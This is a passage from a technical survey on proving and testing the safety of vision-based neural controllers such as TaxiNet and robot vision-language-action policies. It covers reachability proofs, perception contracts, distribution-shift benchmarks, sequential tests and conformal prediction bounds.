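The method needs a known plant and a scene that divides into known parts. Both assumptions hold for a simulator that draws two rods on a plain background, but not for a street. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) addressed the lack of a formula linking position to picture for an aircraft approaching a runway. Estornell and colleagues point out that NNLander-VeriF allows only one kind of change to the picture, a rotation combined with a shift.

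### TaxiNet and its artificial camera

TaxiNet is a neural network that helps an aircraft taxi down a runway. A camera on the right wing films the ground ahead, and the network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

An aircraft 5 metres off the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it steers back by 8.1 degrees. Boeing developed the original system, and researchers have since built smaller versions for verification.

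*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaced the camera with a second network that generates runway images.

1. They took 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, along 200 metres of one runway, and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels.
2. They trained a generator that takes a position, a heading and two extra numbers and outputs a picture. The extra numbers stand for whatever else changes the view, such as where the dashes of the centre line fall.
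3. They joined the generator to the taxiing network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, so ordinary verifiers can handle it.
4. They cut the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next.

This proved that the aircraft stays on the runway, within 10 metres of the centre line, if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If that error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. Cai and colleagues later analysed the generator, the controller and the aircraft's motion over several steps in a single calculation. The earlier method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs.

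These proofs cover every picture the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues checked the generator by measuring how far each training picture was from the nearest picture it could produce. This test is sensible, but it doesn't measure how well the generator covers rain, dusk or a different runway. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers after noticing that extreme values produced flawed pictures. This made the proof easier, but it also reduced the set of pictures the proof covers.

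Other tests show how much the proof depends on that set. Katz and colleagues mention earlier work that found sequences of pixel noise that could steer an aircraft off the runway. Their generator doesn't add such noise, so these failures don't contradict the proof. *SAVER* (2024) used a sampling tool to test an aircraft that started 5 metres off the line with a 10-degree heading error, with random noise added to every pixel. After 100 metres of taxiing, the aircraft could not be relied on to be within 1 metre of the line 90% of the time.

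The property being proved matters as much as the pictures. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. This is much stricter than staying on the runway, which extends 10 metres to each side. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that the proof also assumed that the controller updates its steering exactly once a second.

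### Better pictures, harder proofs

The next test case was emergency braking, where a car must stop before reaching a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. In the version with greyscale images, Cai and colleagues could not determine whether the car would stop in time from 38% of the starting states.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) used the same generator to prove 6,536 of the 10,000 cells of distance and speed safe, and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a GPU. More than half of the proofs, 3,774, came from reasoning backward from the collision as well as forward from the start.

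But the generator's pictures match real simulator frames poorly, scoring only 0.45 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues note that the generator gets the average brightness right but loses the structure of the scene. So the complete result applies to pictures that don't look much like the road.

For the colour version they trained a new generator, which scores 0.82. Its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions that an engineer can name. They settled over 80% of the cells with this generator, and almost all of the rest were still unanalysed. They also had to replace the original distance-estimating network with a simpler one, because the original uses attention, the central operation in transformer networks, for which verifiers can compute only loose bounds. The table shows how hard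 each type of network is to verify.

| Network that estimates distance | Parameters | Cells proved in 10 GPU-hours | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The network that estimates distance most accurately is the hardest to verify. The convolutional network takes less time to verify, but its estimates are less than half as accurate.

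### Contracts between perception and control

Another approach leaves camera images out of the proof. A perception contract limits the error allowed in the network's estimates, for example to 0.6 metres and 1.5 degrees. The engineer proves that the controller is safe as long as the estimates stay within those limits, and separately collects evidence that they do.

The steering rule for TaxiNet is simple enough to derive such a contract by hand. Suppose the network always misreads the position by e_p metres and the heading by e_θ degrees. The aircraft settles where it points straight down the runway and the rule asks for no steering, which gives

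p = −e_p − 0.59e_θ.

The aircraft therefore stays within Boeing's 1.5 metres only if |e_p| + 0.59|e_θ| is at most 1.5. Errors of 0.6 metres and 1.5 degrees just meet this condition. The calculation covers only constant errors, and errors that change over time could push the aircraft somewhat further.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) allows for errors that change at every moment in the most harmful way. The method gives each state a value, which is the closest the aircraft could come to the runway's edge under the worst permitted errors. An aircraft that starts in a state with a positive value is safe. A computer calculates these values on a grid, working backward from the end of the run. With three state variables and 101 grid points for each, this took no more than two seconds. Ten variables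 would need about 10²⁰ points, so the method suits only small systems.

Lin and colleagues set the error bound using a test set of simulator images. With a bound wide enough for 99.68% of the observed errors, they proved that an aircraft starting on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With a bound wide enough for 99.7%, some sequence of errors within the bound takes the aircraft off the runway. They restored safety at 99.7% by changing the two numbers in the steering rule.

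The remaining 0.32% adds up over a run. If each picture independently had a 0.32% chance of producing an error above the bound, a 20-second run with one picture a second would have about a 6% chance of including at least one such error. Most of those runs would probably still be safe, because one bad estimate seldom steers an aircraft off a runway, but the proof doesn't cover them. In practice the errors are not independent, because a shadow that misleads the network in one picture will probably still be there in the next.

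*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a coarser description. It divides the taxiway into discrete positions and treats TaxiNet as a classifier that picks one, so the analysis depends only on which positions the network confuses. Barrier functions can also allow for a stated error in the estimates, but Lin and colleagues warn that such a function may not exist if the error is too large.

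Contracts seem the most useful of these approaches for an engineer with a real camera, because the engineer can test them on individual labelled pictures. The engineer still has to decide which pictures to test.

### Policies with billions of parameters

The controllers in the closed-loop competition have about a thousand neurons at most. The convolutional network in the braking study has 98,000 parameters, while typical vision-language-action policies have roughly 3 to 7 billion. These policies also take in full-size images and free-form instructions, and nobody has a formula for those either.

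A network's architecture can also make it hard to verify. Manganaris and colleagues report that many verification tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks made of simple piecewise-linear units, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. The attention operation in a transformer multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, and bounds on such products loosen quickly as the input range widens. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several passes through a network. A verifier would have to follow all those passes for every possible starting noise, so its errors would build up before the robot moved. Manganaris and colleagues describe existing work on verifying these designs as initial efforts.

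No one appears to have proved a closed-loop safety property of a complete vision-language-action policy. The nearest result concerns a small network attached to one. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026), the large model interprets the picture and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a network with two layers of 32 neurons. This small network also receives laser range scanner readings or the robot's position, and chooses the robot's action.

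The property has the form "if the sensor readings are in this region, the small network never picks any of these actions". It must hold for every list of numbers that the large model could send to the small network. The design is attractive because the proof holds even if the large model misreads the scene completely.

Corsi and colleagues tested it with SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action model, on a simulated indoor robot. They certified 91.2% of the small network's possible inputs. The certificate is statistical, giving 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. The robot might still spend more than 0.5% of its time in the unsafe part, because it doesn't encounter all inputs equally often. Outside the certified region, a separate check replaces unsafe actions while the robot is running.

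In a trial on a physical robot, a related policy had no collisions in 18 runs with the check, while 27.8% of runs without it ended in a collision. At 95% confidence, these 18 runs alone rule out only collision rates above about 15%, so most of the assurance still has to come from the certificate and the check.

The method covers only dangers that the simple sensors can detect. As Corsi and colleagues acknowledge, it can't express a rule against putting a glass cup near the edge of a table. The properties also restrict only one action at a time, so someone still has to show that obeying them at every step keeps the robot safe, given how quickly it can stop and turn.

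### When the equations are wrong

Manganaris and colleagues consider the need for highly accurate models a basic limit of set-based reachability, and say that most successful examples are small simulated systems. Real machines differ from their models in several ways. The car from the barrier example brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it stops from 10 metres per second in 10 metres. On a wet floor that allows only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres. If the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, it needs another metre. Wear gradually changes these figures, so measurements from a new car stop applying.

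Contact is harder to describe. When a gripper touches a cup, the forces change abruptly, and an error of a millimetre can decide whether it touches the cup at all. Adding a small error to smooth equations doesn't capture this, so the model has to include both the case where the gripper touches the cup and the case where it misses.

Engineers usually estimate a bound on the model's error from recorded runs. At each step they compare the measured next state with the prediction:

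w_k = x_(k+1) − f(x_k, u_k).

They then take the largest errors they have seen, often add a margin, and verify the controller against every disturbance up to that size. Sensor noise also contributes to the measured errors and can make the bound larger than necessary.

Suppose an engineer records 1,000 such errors and uses the largest as the bound. If later steps resemble the recorded ones, the error at each step has about a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding the bound. A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 180,000 steps an hour, so its error would exceed the bound about 180 times an hour. It would do so more often if the robot met a wet floor and the recordings included none.

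If the bound on the model's error is too small, the proof is valid for the model but doesn't cover the real machine. For example, if the engineer allows the car's braking to vary by 0.5, the proof assumes a stopping distance of at most 11.1 metres, and the car can still hit the wall on the wet floor. If the bound is too large, the proof fails or the machine becomes useless. Allowing the braking to vary by 3 raises the assumed stopping distance to 25 metres, so the car would have to drive very slowly through a narrow warehouse. The usual remedy is to measure the braking on each floor the car will use and list those floors in the operational design domain, because a separate bound for each floor can be much tighter than one for all of them.

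### How far proofs can reach

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from small controllers to powerful AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, sets out a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in that model. The certificate may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. The argument for the framework is that tests can't cover everything a capable system might do, whereas a proof covers every situation in the model.

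Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that no proof can establish that its symbols match the physical world. He expects guarantees to cover only rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods. He also argued that the most serious threats involve systems such as biology and human behaviour, which nobody can model in enough detail.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replied to its critics in 2025 that its guarantees are relative to a world model and were never meant to provide certainty about the real world. Supporters also note that engineers rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft and add safety margins.

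The camera studies support Dickson's central point. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and one of them, Clark Barrett, also co-authored the guaranteed-safe framework. So the two sides largely agree that the model is the weak point, but disagree about how far measurement can make up for it.

That depends on the system. For a car braking on a known floor, a few measurements with margins are enough to answer most of the question, and Dickson's objection matters little in practice. For a runway camera, engineers have to rely on sample images and judge which conditions they represent. For an AI system that acts through other people, nobody has a model comparable to the equations of a car, and success with small controllers is weak evidence that anyone will find one.

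A proof based on an imperfect model can still make testing easier. With a proved contract, an engineer mainly has to check whether TaxiNet's errors stay within the stated bounds in the conditions where the aircraft will operate, rather than test whole taxi runs with every combination of starting position and sequence of pictures.

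## Measuring how performance falls when conditions change

An engineer who has proved a contract for TaxiNet still has to measure the network's errors at dusk or in rain. Almost everything known about how vision-language-action policies perform under new conditions comes from trials. The usual method is to change one condition, run the robot with and without the change, and report how far its success rate falls.

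### Kinds of change

A tester starts by listing what may differ between the laboratory and the place of use.

| What changes | Example | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting or camera | Half the lamps are off; someone knocks the camera | What the network sees |
| Objects | A taller mug, a patterned towel | What the network sees, and the forces of contact |
| Layout | The bowl stands elsewhere; extra objects lie on the table | What the network sees, and the path the arm must take |
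| Robot body | The base parks 5 cm off; a gripper wears down | The starting state or the plant |
| Delay | Images arrive a fifth of a second late | The link between plant and controller |
| Instruction | "Put" becomes "place" | What the network takes the task to be |

If a worn gripper or delayed images cause a large drop in performance, an engineer should also recheck any proof that relied on the old model.

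A change may be static, meaning it is in place before the run and stays fixed, or it may occur at runtime. A mug that starts in an unusual place is a static change. If someone moves the mug while the arm is reaching for it, the policy also has to detect the change and correct the arm's movement.

Before seeing any results, the tester then sets a few levels of severity for each factor. The operational design domain is the best guide to these levels. If the light in a warehouse varies between 150 and 600 lux, the tests should cover both ends of that range. One level below 150 lux is also worth testing, because it shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses just outside the permitted conditions.

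### Matched trials

Some starting positions are harder than others, so results can differ between two sets of runs even if the changed condition has no effect. A matched trial removes this source of variation by repeating the same start with only one factor changed. A simulator can repeat the start exactly, including the random numbers that the policy uses. On a real robot, an operator can only approximate it by putting the objects back on marked positions.

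*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action policy, on four simulated kitchen tasks, such as washing lettuce. Each task had 20 starts, and the policy ran from each start once in normal conditions and once under each of twelve changes, making 1,040 runs in total. In normal conditions, the policy succeeded in 59 of 80 runs (73.8%).

| Change | Levels | Mild | Medium | Severe |
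|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer light | 80%, 60%, 40% of normal | 0.725 | 0.763 | 0.713 |
| Camera turned | Up to 2°, 6°, 10° | 0.738 | 0.550 | 0.600 |
| Robot parked off position | Typically 2, 5, 10 cm and 2°, 5°, 10° | 0.663 | 0.588 | 0.475 |
| Blurred images | Blur width 1, 2, 4 | 0.550 | 0.225 | 0 |

As blur increases, the policy eventually fails every task, while dimmer light has no detectable effect. The policy did worse under the medium camera change than under the severe one, but the difference is only four runs in 80 and could be due to chance.

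The success rate can stay the same even when the outcomes of individual runs change. With the mild camera change, the policy succeeded in 59 of 80 runs, as before, but four successes became failures and four failures became successes. The new angle probably didn't help in the four runs that newly succeeded. A slightly different picture leads to a slightly different movement, which can change the outcome of a borderline run in either direction.

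Matching the starts also made the estimate more precise. Because only eight outcomes changed, the 95% interval for the effect of the mild camera change is roughly 7 percentage points either side of zero. With unrelated starts, the interval would have been about 14 points either side, and the team would have needed four times as many runs to narrow it to 7.

Wang and colleagues also recorded how far each run got. The medium camera change and the mild blur both lowered the success rate by 0.188, but 36% of the new failures under blur came before the robot finished the first stage of the task, compared with 19% under the camera change. Under the heaviest blur, all 59 runs that had succeeded in normal conditions failed during the first stage. A robot that can't begin a task probably can't make out the scene, whereas one that fails near the end may only need more precise movements.

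The study covers one policy, GR00T, on tasks that it already did fairly well. Wang and colleagues screened 16 tasks and kept the four on which GR00T succeeded in at least 12 of 20 normal runs. This makes sense, because if a policy always fails under normal conditions, its success rate can't fall when conditions change. Two other policies succeeded in only one and two of 40 normal runs, so the team didn't test them further.

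### What a number of trials can support

Suppose a robot succeeds in 17 of 20 trials. The observed success rate is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%, so the true failure rate could be more than a third. With 170 successes in 200 trials, the interval narrows to about 79% to 90%.

A fall in success is harder to establish, because the rates before and after the change are both uncertain. If the same robot succeeds in 12 of 20 unmatched trials under dim light, its observed success rate has fallen 25 points, from 85% to 60%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, so the tester can't yet conclude that the dim light caused the fall.

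Showing that a failure is rare takes far more evidence. If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 trials. To show that a robot causes a serious accident less than once in a million hours, a company would need about 3 million hours of operation without one. A hundred robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years to do this. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and a major software update could restart the count. Tests alone therefore can't support such a claim before a robot goes into service.

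All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. They also apply only to the network tested, because training the same design again with different random numbers can produce a network that behaves differently in new conditions.

### Comparing two policies

Engineers often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one, or whether one policy does worse in changed conditions, and they can use the same test for both. Each trial on a real robot takes someone's time, so engineers can be tempted to stop as soon as the result looks clear, or to add a few trials if it doesn't.

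An ordinary 5% significance test wrongly reports a difference between two equally good policies 5% of the time if the tester applies it once, after a number of trials fixed in advance. If the tester applies it at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first positive result, the error rate rises to about 14%.

A sequential test allows the tester to look after every trial. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose one called N-SCORE, which keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one with each policy, the tester multiplies the evidence by

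1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, each between 0 and 1. The number ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one pair counts, and the method chooses it from earlier results only. When the evidence reaches 20, the tester stops and declares the new policy better. If the new policy is in fact no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks.

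In this example, ξ = 0.5 and each trial scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. A pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss bring the evidence to 25.6, which is enough. If the new policy loses one pair, it needs ten wins.

N-SCORE can also use partial-credit scores. A policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero, but their partial-credit scores would differ immediately. On existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that use a fixed number of trials.

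*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) had earlier introduced STEP, a sequential test for trials scored only as success or failure. The tester sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP calculates beforehand which results would justify stopping at each point. The researchers tried STEP and two older sequential tests on real robots.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run for each | Trials needed for each |
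|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late in training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 17 to 23 |
| Cleaning a spill, familiar towel and mug or new ones | 80% and 28% | 50 | 7 to 14 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with extra objects more or less often | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

The spill-cleaning result is also an example of distribution shift. The policy's success rate fell from 80% to 28% when the towel was checkered and the mug was taller and a different colour. About a dozen trials are enough to detect a fall that large, but reliably distinguishing a 68% success rate from 76% would take roughly 400 trials of each policy. Many robot experiments run between 10 and 60 trials.

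### Changes during a run

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies under 22 static and 20 runtime changes. It used eight tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many policies now score close to 100%. The table gives average success rates for five of the policies.

| Policy | Normal conditions | Static changes | Runtime changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
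| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π₀.₅ | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

Every policy lost at least 25 points under static changes and at least 16 under runtime changes, where the average loss was 26.5. Scores in normal conditions poorly predicted scores under changed conditions. FastWAM beat π₀.₅ by 4.5 points in normal conditions but trailed it by 3.7 under runtime changes and by almost 11 under static changes.

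Some failures suggest that the policies had learned patterns specific to the benchmark instead of the task. They reached for the target's usual training position after the testers moved it, and they still made grasping motions after the testers removed it. They also moved in much the same way when the testers replaced the instruction with meaningless text. Most policies still succeed about 90% of the time with a reworded instruction, which is one of the best results on the benchmark. This doesn't show that they understood the new wording, because a policy that ignored the instruction would do about as well.

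Tests that change conditions before a run can't replace tests that change them during it. LingBot-VA succeeded in 57% of runs when the container for the object started in a new place, but in only 29% when the container moved during the run. With camera changes, it succeeded in only 6% of runs when the change came before the run and 61% when it came during the run. This may be because a camera shift partway through a run doesn't affect the robot's first movements.

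Further experiments examined why policies fail after a disturbance. After the target object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of runs with live images and in none with images frozen just before the move. It therefore made almost no use of the new images. Looking more often didn't reliably help. Across five policies and five kinds of disturbance, average success was 21.6% when the robot carried out its whole planned chunk of actions before looking again, 24.1% when it looked after half the chunk, and 19.2% when it looked after an eighth.

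Holding the robot still after a disturbance worked much better. It raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies, although it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16. The simulator causes the disturbances, so their timing is known. A real robot would need to detect them, and a later section covers detectors that do this.

### Changes in combination

Real conditions rarely change one at a time, and policies that cope with each change separately can fail when two occur together. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π₀.₅ succeeded in 70% of runs under one static change and 92.5% under another. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would succeed in about 65% of runs under both, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. The other four policies in this experiment succeeded in 9% to 13% of runs.

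That figure is exactly one eighth, and the benchmark has eight tasks, so the policies may be succeeding on one task and failing on the other seven. When five very different policies all end up at about the same rate, a tester should check that every task is still physically possible under the combined change.

The benchmark's 42 changes make 861 pairs and 11,480 sets of three, before counting levels of severity, so nobody can test every combination. It is sensible to test changes that tend to occur together. For example, dusk brings dim light and long shadows, and a robot at the end of a busy shift may have a warm motor and a dirty lens.

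### Whether training can make a policy robust

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested whether a small amount of extra training helps. The researchers trained π₀.₅ further on eight tasks, with ten demonstrations each, and tested it on other tasks under five kinds of change.

| Change | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object moved | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Container moved | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
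| Camera moved | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Robot's own position changed | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

The average across the five changes rose by 22 points, but more than two thirds of that gain came from the obstacle. The average gain on the other four was just under 9 points. π₀.₅ learned to go around an obstacle from very few examples, but it still failed four times in five when the camera moved.

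The policy had to handle new tasks, but apparently only the kinds of change it had met in the extra training. The experiment therefore supports training for changes an engineer can foresee, but gives little reason to expect that this training will protect against unforeseen ones.

Training a policy on many tasks may help it cope with changed conditions. The Toyota Research Institute tested this in simulation and in 1,800 real-robot trials for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The real-robot comparisons were randomized and blind, with 50 runs for each task, policy and condition. In simulation, policies trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one outperformed policies trained only on that task in 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and 10 of 16 under changed conditions, counting only statistically clear differences. On the real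 robot, the policies first trained on many tasks also did better overall in both conditions.

### From simulation to real robots

*RoboCasa-Shift* and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* ran entirely in simulation, so an engineer needs to know whether a drop in simulated performance predicts a drop on a real robot. Several teams have measured the correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 if the two move together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, and *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 over three tasks. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for success in general manipulation but 0.84 for the total score. In one of its simulated tasks, the legs of a pair of glasses could fold after a failed attempt, which left the policy in a situation it couldn't handle.

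Simulated and real success rates can be highly correlated without being close. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated runs and in 50%, 40% and 30% of real ones, the correlation is 1, although the simulator overestimates each rate by 40 percentage points. The correlation can also be high mainly because some policies are much better than others in all conditions, even if the simulator mispredicts how much each policy's performance falls when conditions change.

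In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested drops in performance more directly. They ran three policies on two tasks, in normal conditions and with a changed target object or location. They ran each of the twelve combinations 30 times in simulation and 30 times on a real Franka robot arm. The three policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm in all four combinations of task and condition. When conditions changed, performance also moved in the same direction in both, except in one case where the real success rate was already close to zero. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.91.

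The simulated and real rates of breaking a safety rule, such as knocking an object over, had a correlation of 0.09, which is almost none. Part of the mismatch may come from the measurements. With 30 runs, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, and an operator judged safety on the real robot while a program judged it in simulation. Even so, an engineer shouldn't take a simulated accident rate as an estimate of the real one.

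Real and simulated tests agree about lighting. *RoboCasa-Shift* found that dimmer light had almost no effect in simulation, and lighting also had the smallest effect in the real-robot trials of *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026). Extra objects on the table had the largest effect in those trials, so a tester with little time on the robot should probably start with them.

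A few real trials can also correct a simulated estimate. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, describes SureSim, which pairs real trials with simulated ones and shifts the simulated estimate by the average difference. If a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs, and its success rate over 50 matched pairs is 12 points lower on the robot than in simulation, the corrected estimate is 68%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs, so more simulation would hardly reduce it.

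### Ranking networks with a verifier

Trials cover only the conditions someone thought to sample. For small networks, a verifier can compare candidate controllers over a whole range of inputs, including inputs that were not in any of their training data.

The method relies on randomness in training. Engineers can train the same design many times on the same data and get networks that perform equally well in familiar conditions but behave differently in unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar input usually has many wrong answers and few good ones, so networks that respond well should tend to agree, while those that respond badly should differ from the rest.

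Suppose one network outputs x and another outputs the smaller of x and 1. Their outputs are identical on training data between −1 and 1, but differ by up to 2 if the range of use extends to 3. To find this largest difference, the engineer joins the two networks so that they share an input, then uses a verifier to check whether any input in the range makes the outputs differ by more than a chosen amount. Repeating the check with larger or smaller amounts narrows down its size. The engineer does this for every pair of networks, removes the quarter whose outputs differ most from the others' on average, and repeats the process until the remaining networks agree about equally well.

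Researchers tested the method on four problems with the verifier Marabou. All the candidates had performed well in training conditions.

| Problem | New conditions | Candidates | Poor in new conditions | Kept | Poor among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | A much longer track | 16 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | A more distant goal and a fast start the wrong way | 16 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
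| Controlling internet traffic | Far heavier congestion | 16 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Adding two numbers from a list | Numbers up to 100 times larger | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Picking the same numbers of networks at random would avoid every poor one in all four problems about once in 60,000 attempts. The addition test was easier than it looks, because the researchers chose its pool from the five best and five worst of 50 networks. In some cases they replaced the verifier with a faster gradient-based search, which missed the largest disagreements and kept poor networks.

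Agreement is still only indirect evidence, because all the candidates learn from the same data and could make the same mistake. The method also discards some good networks and needs a great deal of computation. The pole-balancing problem alone took 48,000 verifier queries, for networks with four inputs. The method can't yet be applied to policies that use camera images, and it doesn't test the closed loop. It is most useful for deciding which of several small controllers to test further.

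### Why there is no single robustness score

Success falls by an average of 19 points across the twelve changed conditions in *RoboCasa-Shift*, but by 9 without the three blur conditions. Blur may matter a great deal to a kitchen robot whose lens steams up and very little to one in a dry warehouse, so neither average is right for both. Researchers also choose how severe to make each change, and Wang and colleagues point out that a severe change in one factor is not necessarily comparable to a severe change in another.

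Even with identical tests, the robustness ranking can depend on whether the drop in success rate is measured in percentage points or as a share of the normal rate. Under runtime changes, OpenVLA lost fewer points than OpenVLA-OFT (28 against 32.5), but OpenVLA-OFT kept more of its normal success rate (67% against 56%). OpenVLA-OFT also succeeded far more often in the changed conditions, which is what most users would care about.

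A high average success rate can hide near-total failure under one condition. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π₀.₅ averaged 66.7% under static changes but succeeded in less than 1% of runs under one of them, which affects how the robot carries out its actions. Fifteen of the 17 policies succeeded in 5% of runs or fewer under this change. The other two, X-VLA and LingBot-VA, succeeded in 72% and 87%.

Weaknesses also differ between policies and between benchmarks. Peng and colleagues found that new backgrounds and changed target objects harmed π₀.₅ the most, whereas rewording the instruction almost eliminated SmolVLA's safe successes. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, rewording was among the least harmful changes for most policies.

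Success rates also leave out safety. In Peng and colleagues' simulated tests, between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke a safety rule. A low violation rate can be misleading too. Before extra training, π₀.₅ touched the task's objects in 41% of runs and broke a rule in 54% of those, for an overall violation rate of 22%. After training, it touched them in 84% of runs and broke a rule in 21% of those, or 17.5% overall. The overall rate fell only slightly, although the policy had become much safer when it touched the objects. A policy that freezes in unfamiliar conditions would likewise appear to become safer.

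A tester can calculate an overall score for one site by weighting each condition by how often it occurs there. If a robot spends 90% of its time in normal light, where it succeeds in 95% of tasks, and 10% in dim light, where it succeeds in 60%, its overall success rate is 91.5%. That figure helps in planning how much work the robot will get done. But if a failure in dim light could injure someone, the decision to deploy should depend on the 60% success rate in dim light.

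## Statistical guarantees and safeguards during operation

Success rates measure a robot's performance over many runs. An engineer must also decide how much error to allow for in the next run, and what the robot should do if the run starts to go wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no equations for the robot or its controller, can set the error allowance. Monitors, safety filters and backup controllers act while the robot is running.

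### A bound from 99 runs

Suppose a warehouse robot has to follow a planned path. An engineer scores each run by the robot's greatest distance from the path, so a higher score means a worse run. To get a bound that holds with 95% probability, the engineer takes the 95th smallest score from 99 calibration runs. If that score is 0.32 metres, the next run will stay within 0.32 metres of its path with a probability of at least 95%.

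Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. With K calibration runs and an accepted failure probability δ, the bound is the score with rank

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

With 99 runs, the 95% bound is the 95th smallest score, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. The proof is a counting argument. The next run's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the bound only if it lands in one of the top five. The argument doesn't depend on the controller's design, so it works as well for a policy with billions of parameters as for a small network. A 95% bound needs at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 it is the largest score. A 99.9% bound needs at least 999 runs.

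The score records the worst moment of a run, so the bound covers the whole run rather than single pictures, as the earlier TaxiNet error bound did. The score can also be the error in a forecast. Wan and colleagues describe monitors that predict the temporal-logic margin of a run before it ends and attach a conformal allowance to the prediction. If the predicted margin is 0.5 metres and the allowance is 0.32, the real margin is at least 0.18 metres with the chosen probability.

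The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For about nine in ten sets of 99 runs, the true figure lies between about 91% and 98%. The bound also doesn't limit how bad the remaining runs can be, so the robot might miss its path by 0.33 metres or by 3 metres. To address this, Cleaveland and colleagues estimate risk measures such as conditional value-at-risk, which is the average result over the worst runs (the worst 5%, for example).

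### When the next run is different

The counting argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration runs and the new run does not affect their joint probabilities. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this assumption. The assumption fails if the tyres wear down, the robot moves to another building, or the engineer updates the controller after calibration.

The total-variation distance between old and new operating conditions is the largest difference the change makes to the probability of any event. If the distance is 0.10 and a run has a 95% probability of staying within its bound under the old conditions, that probability is at least 85% under the new ones.

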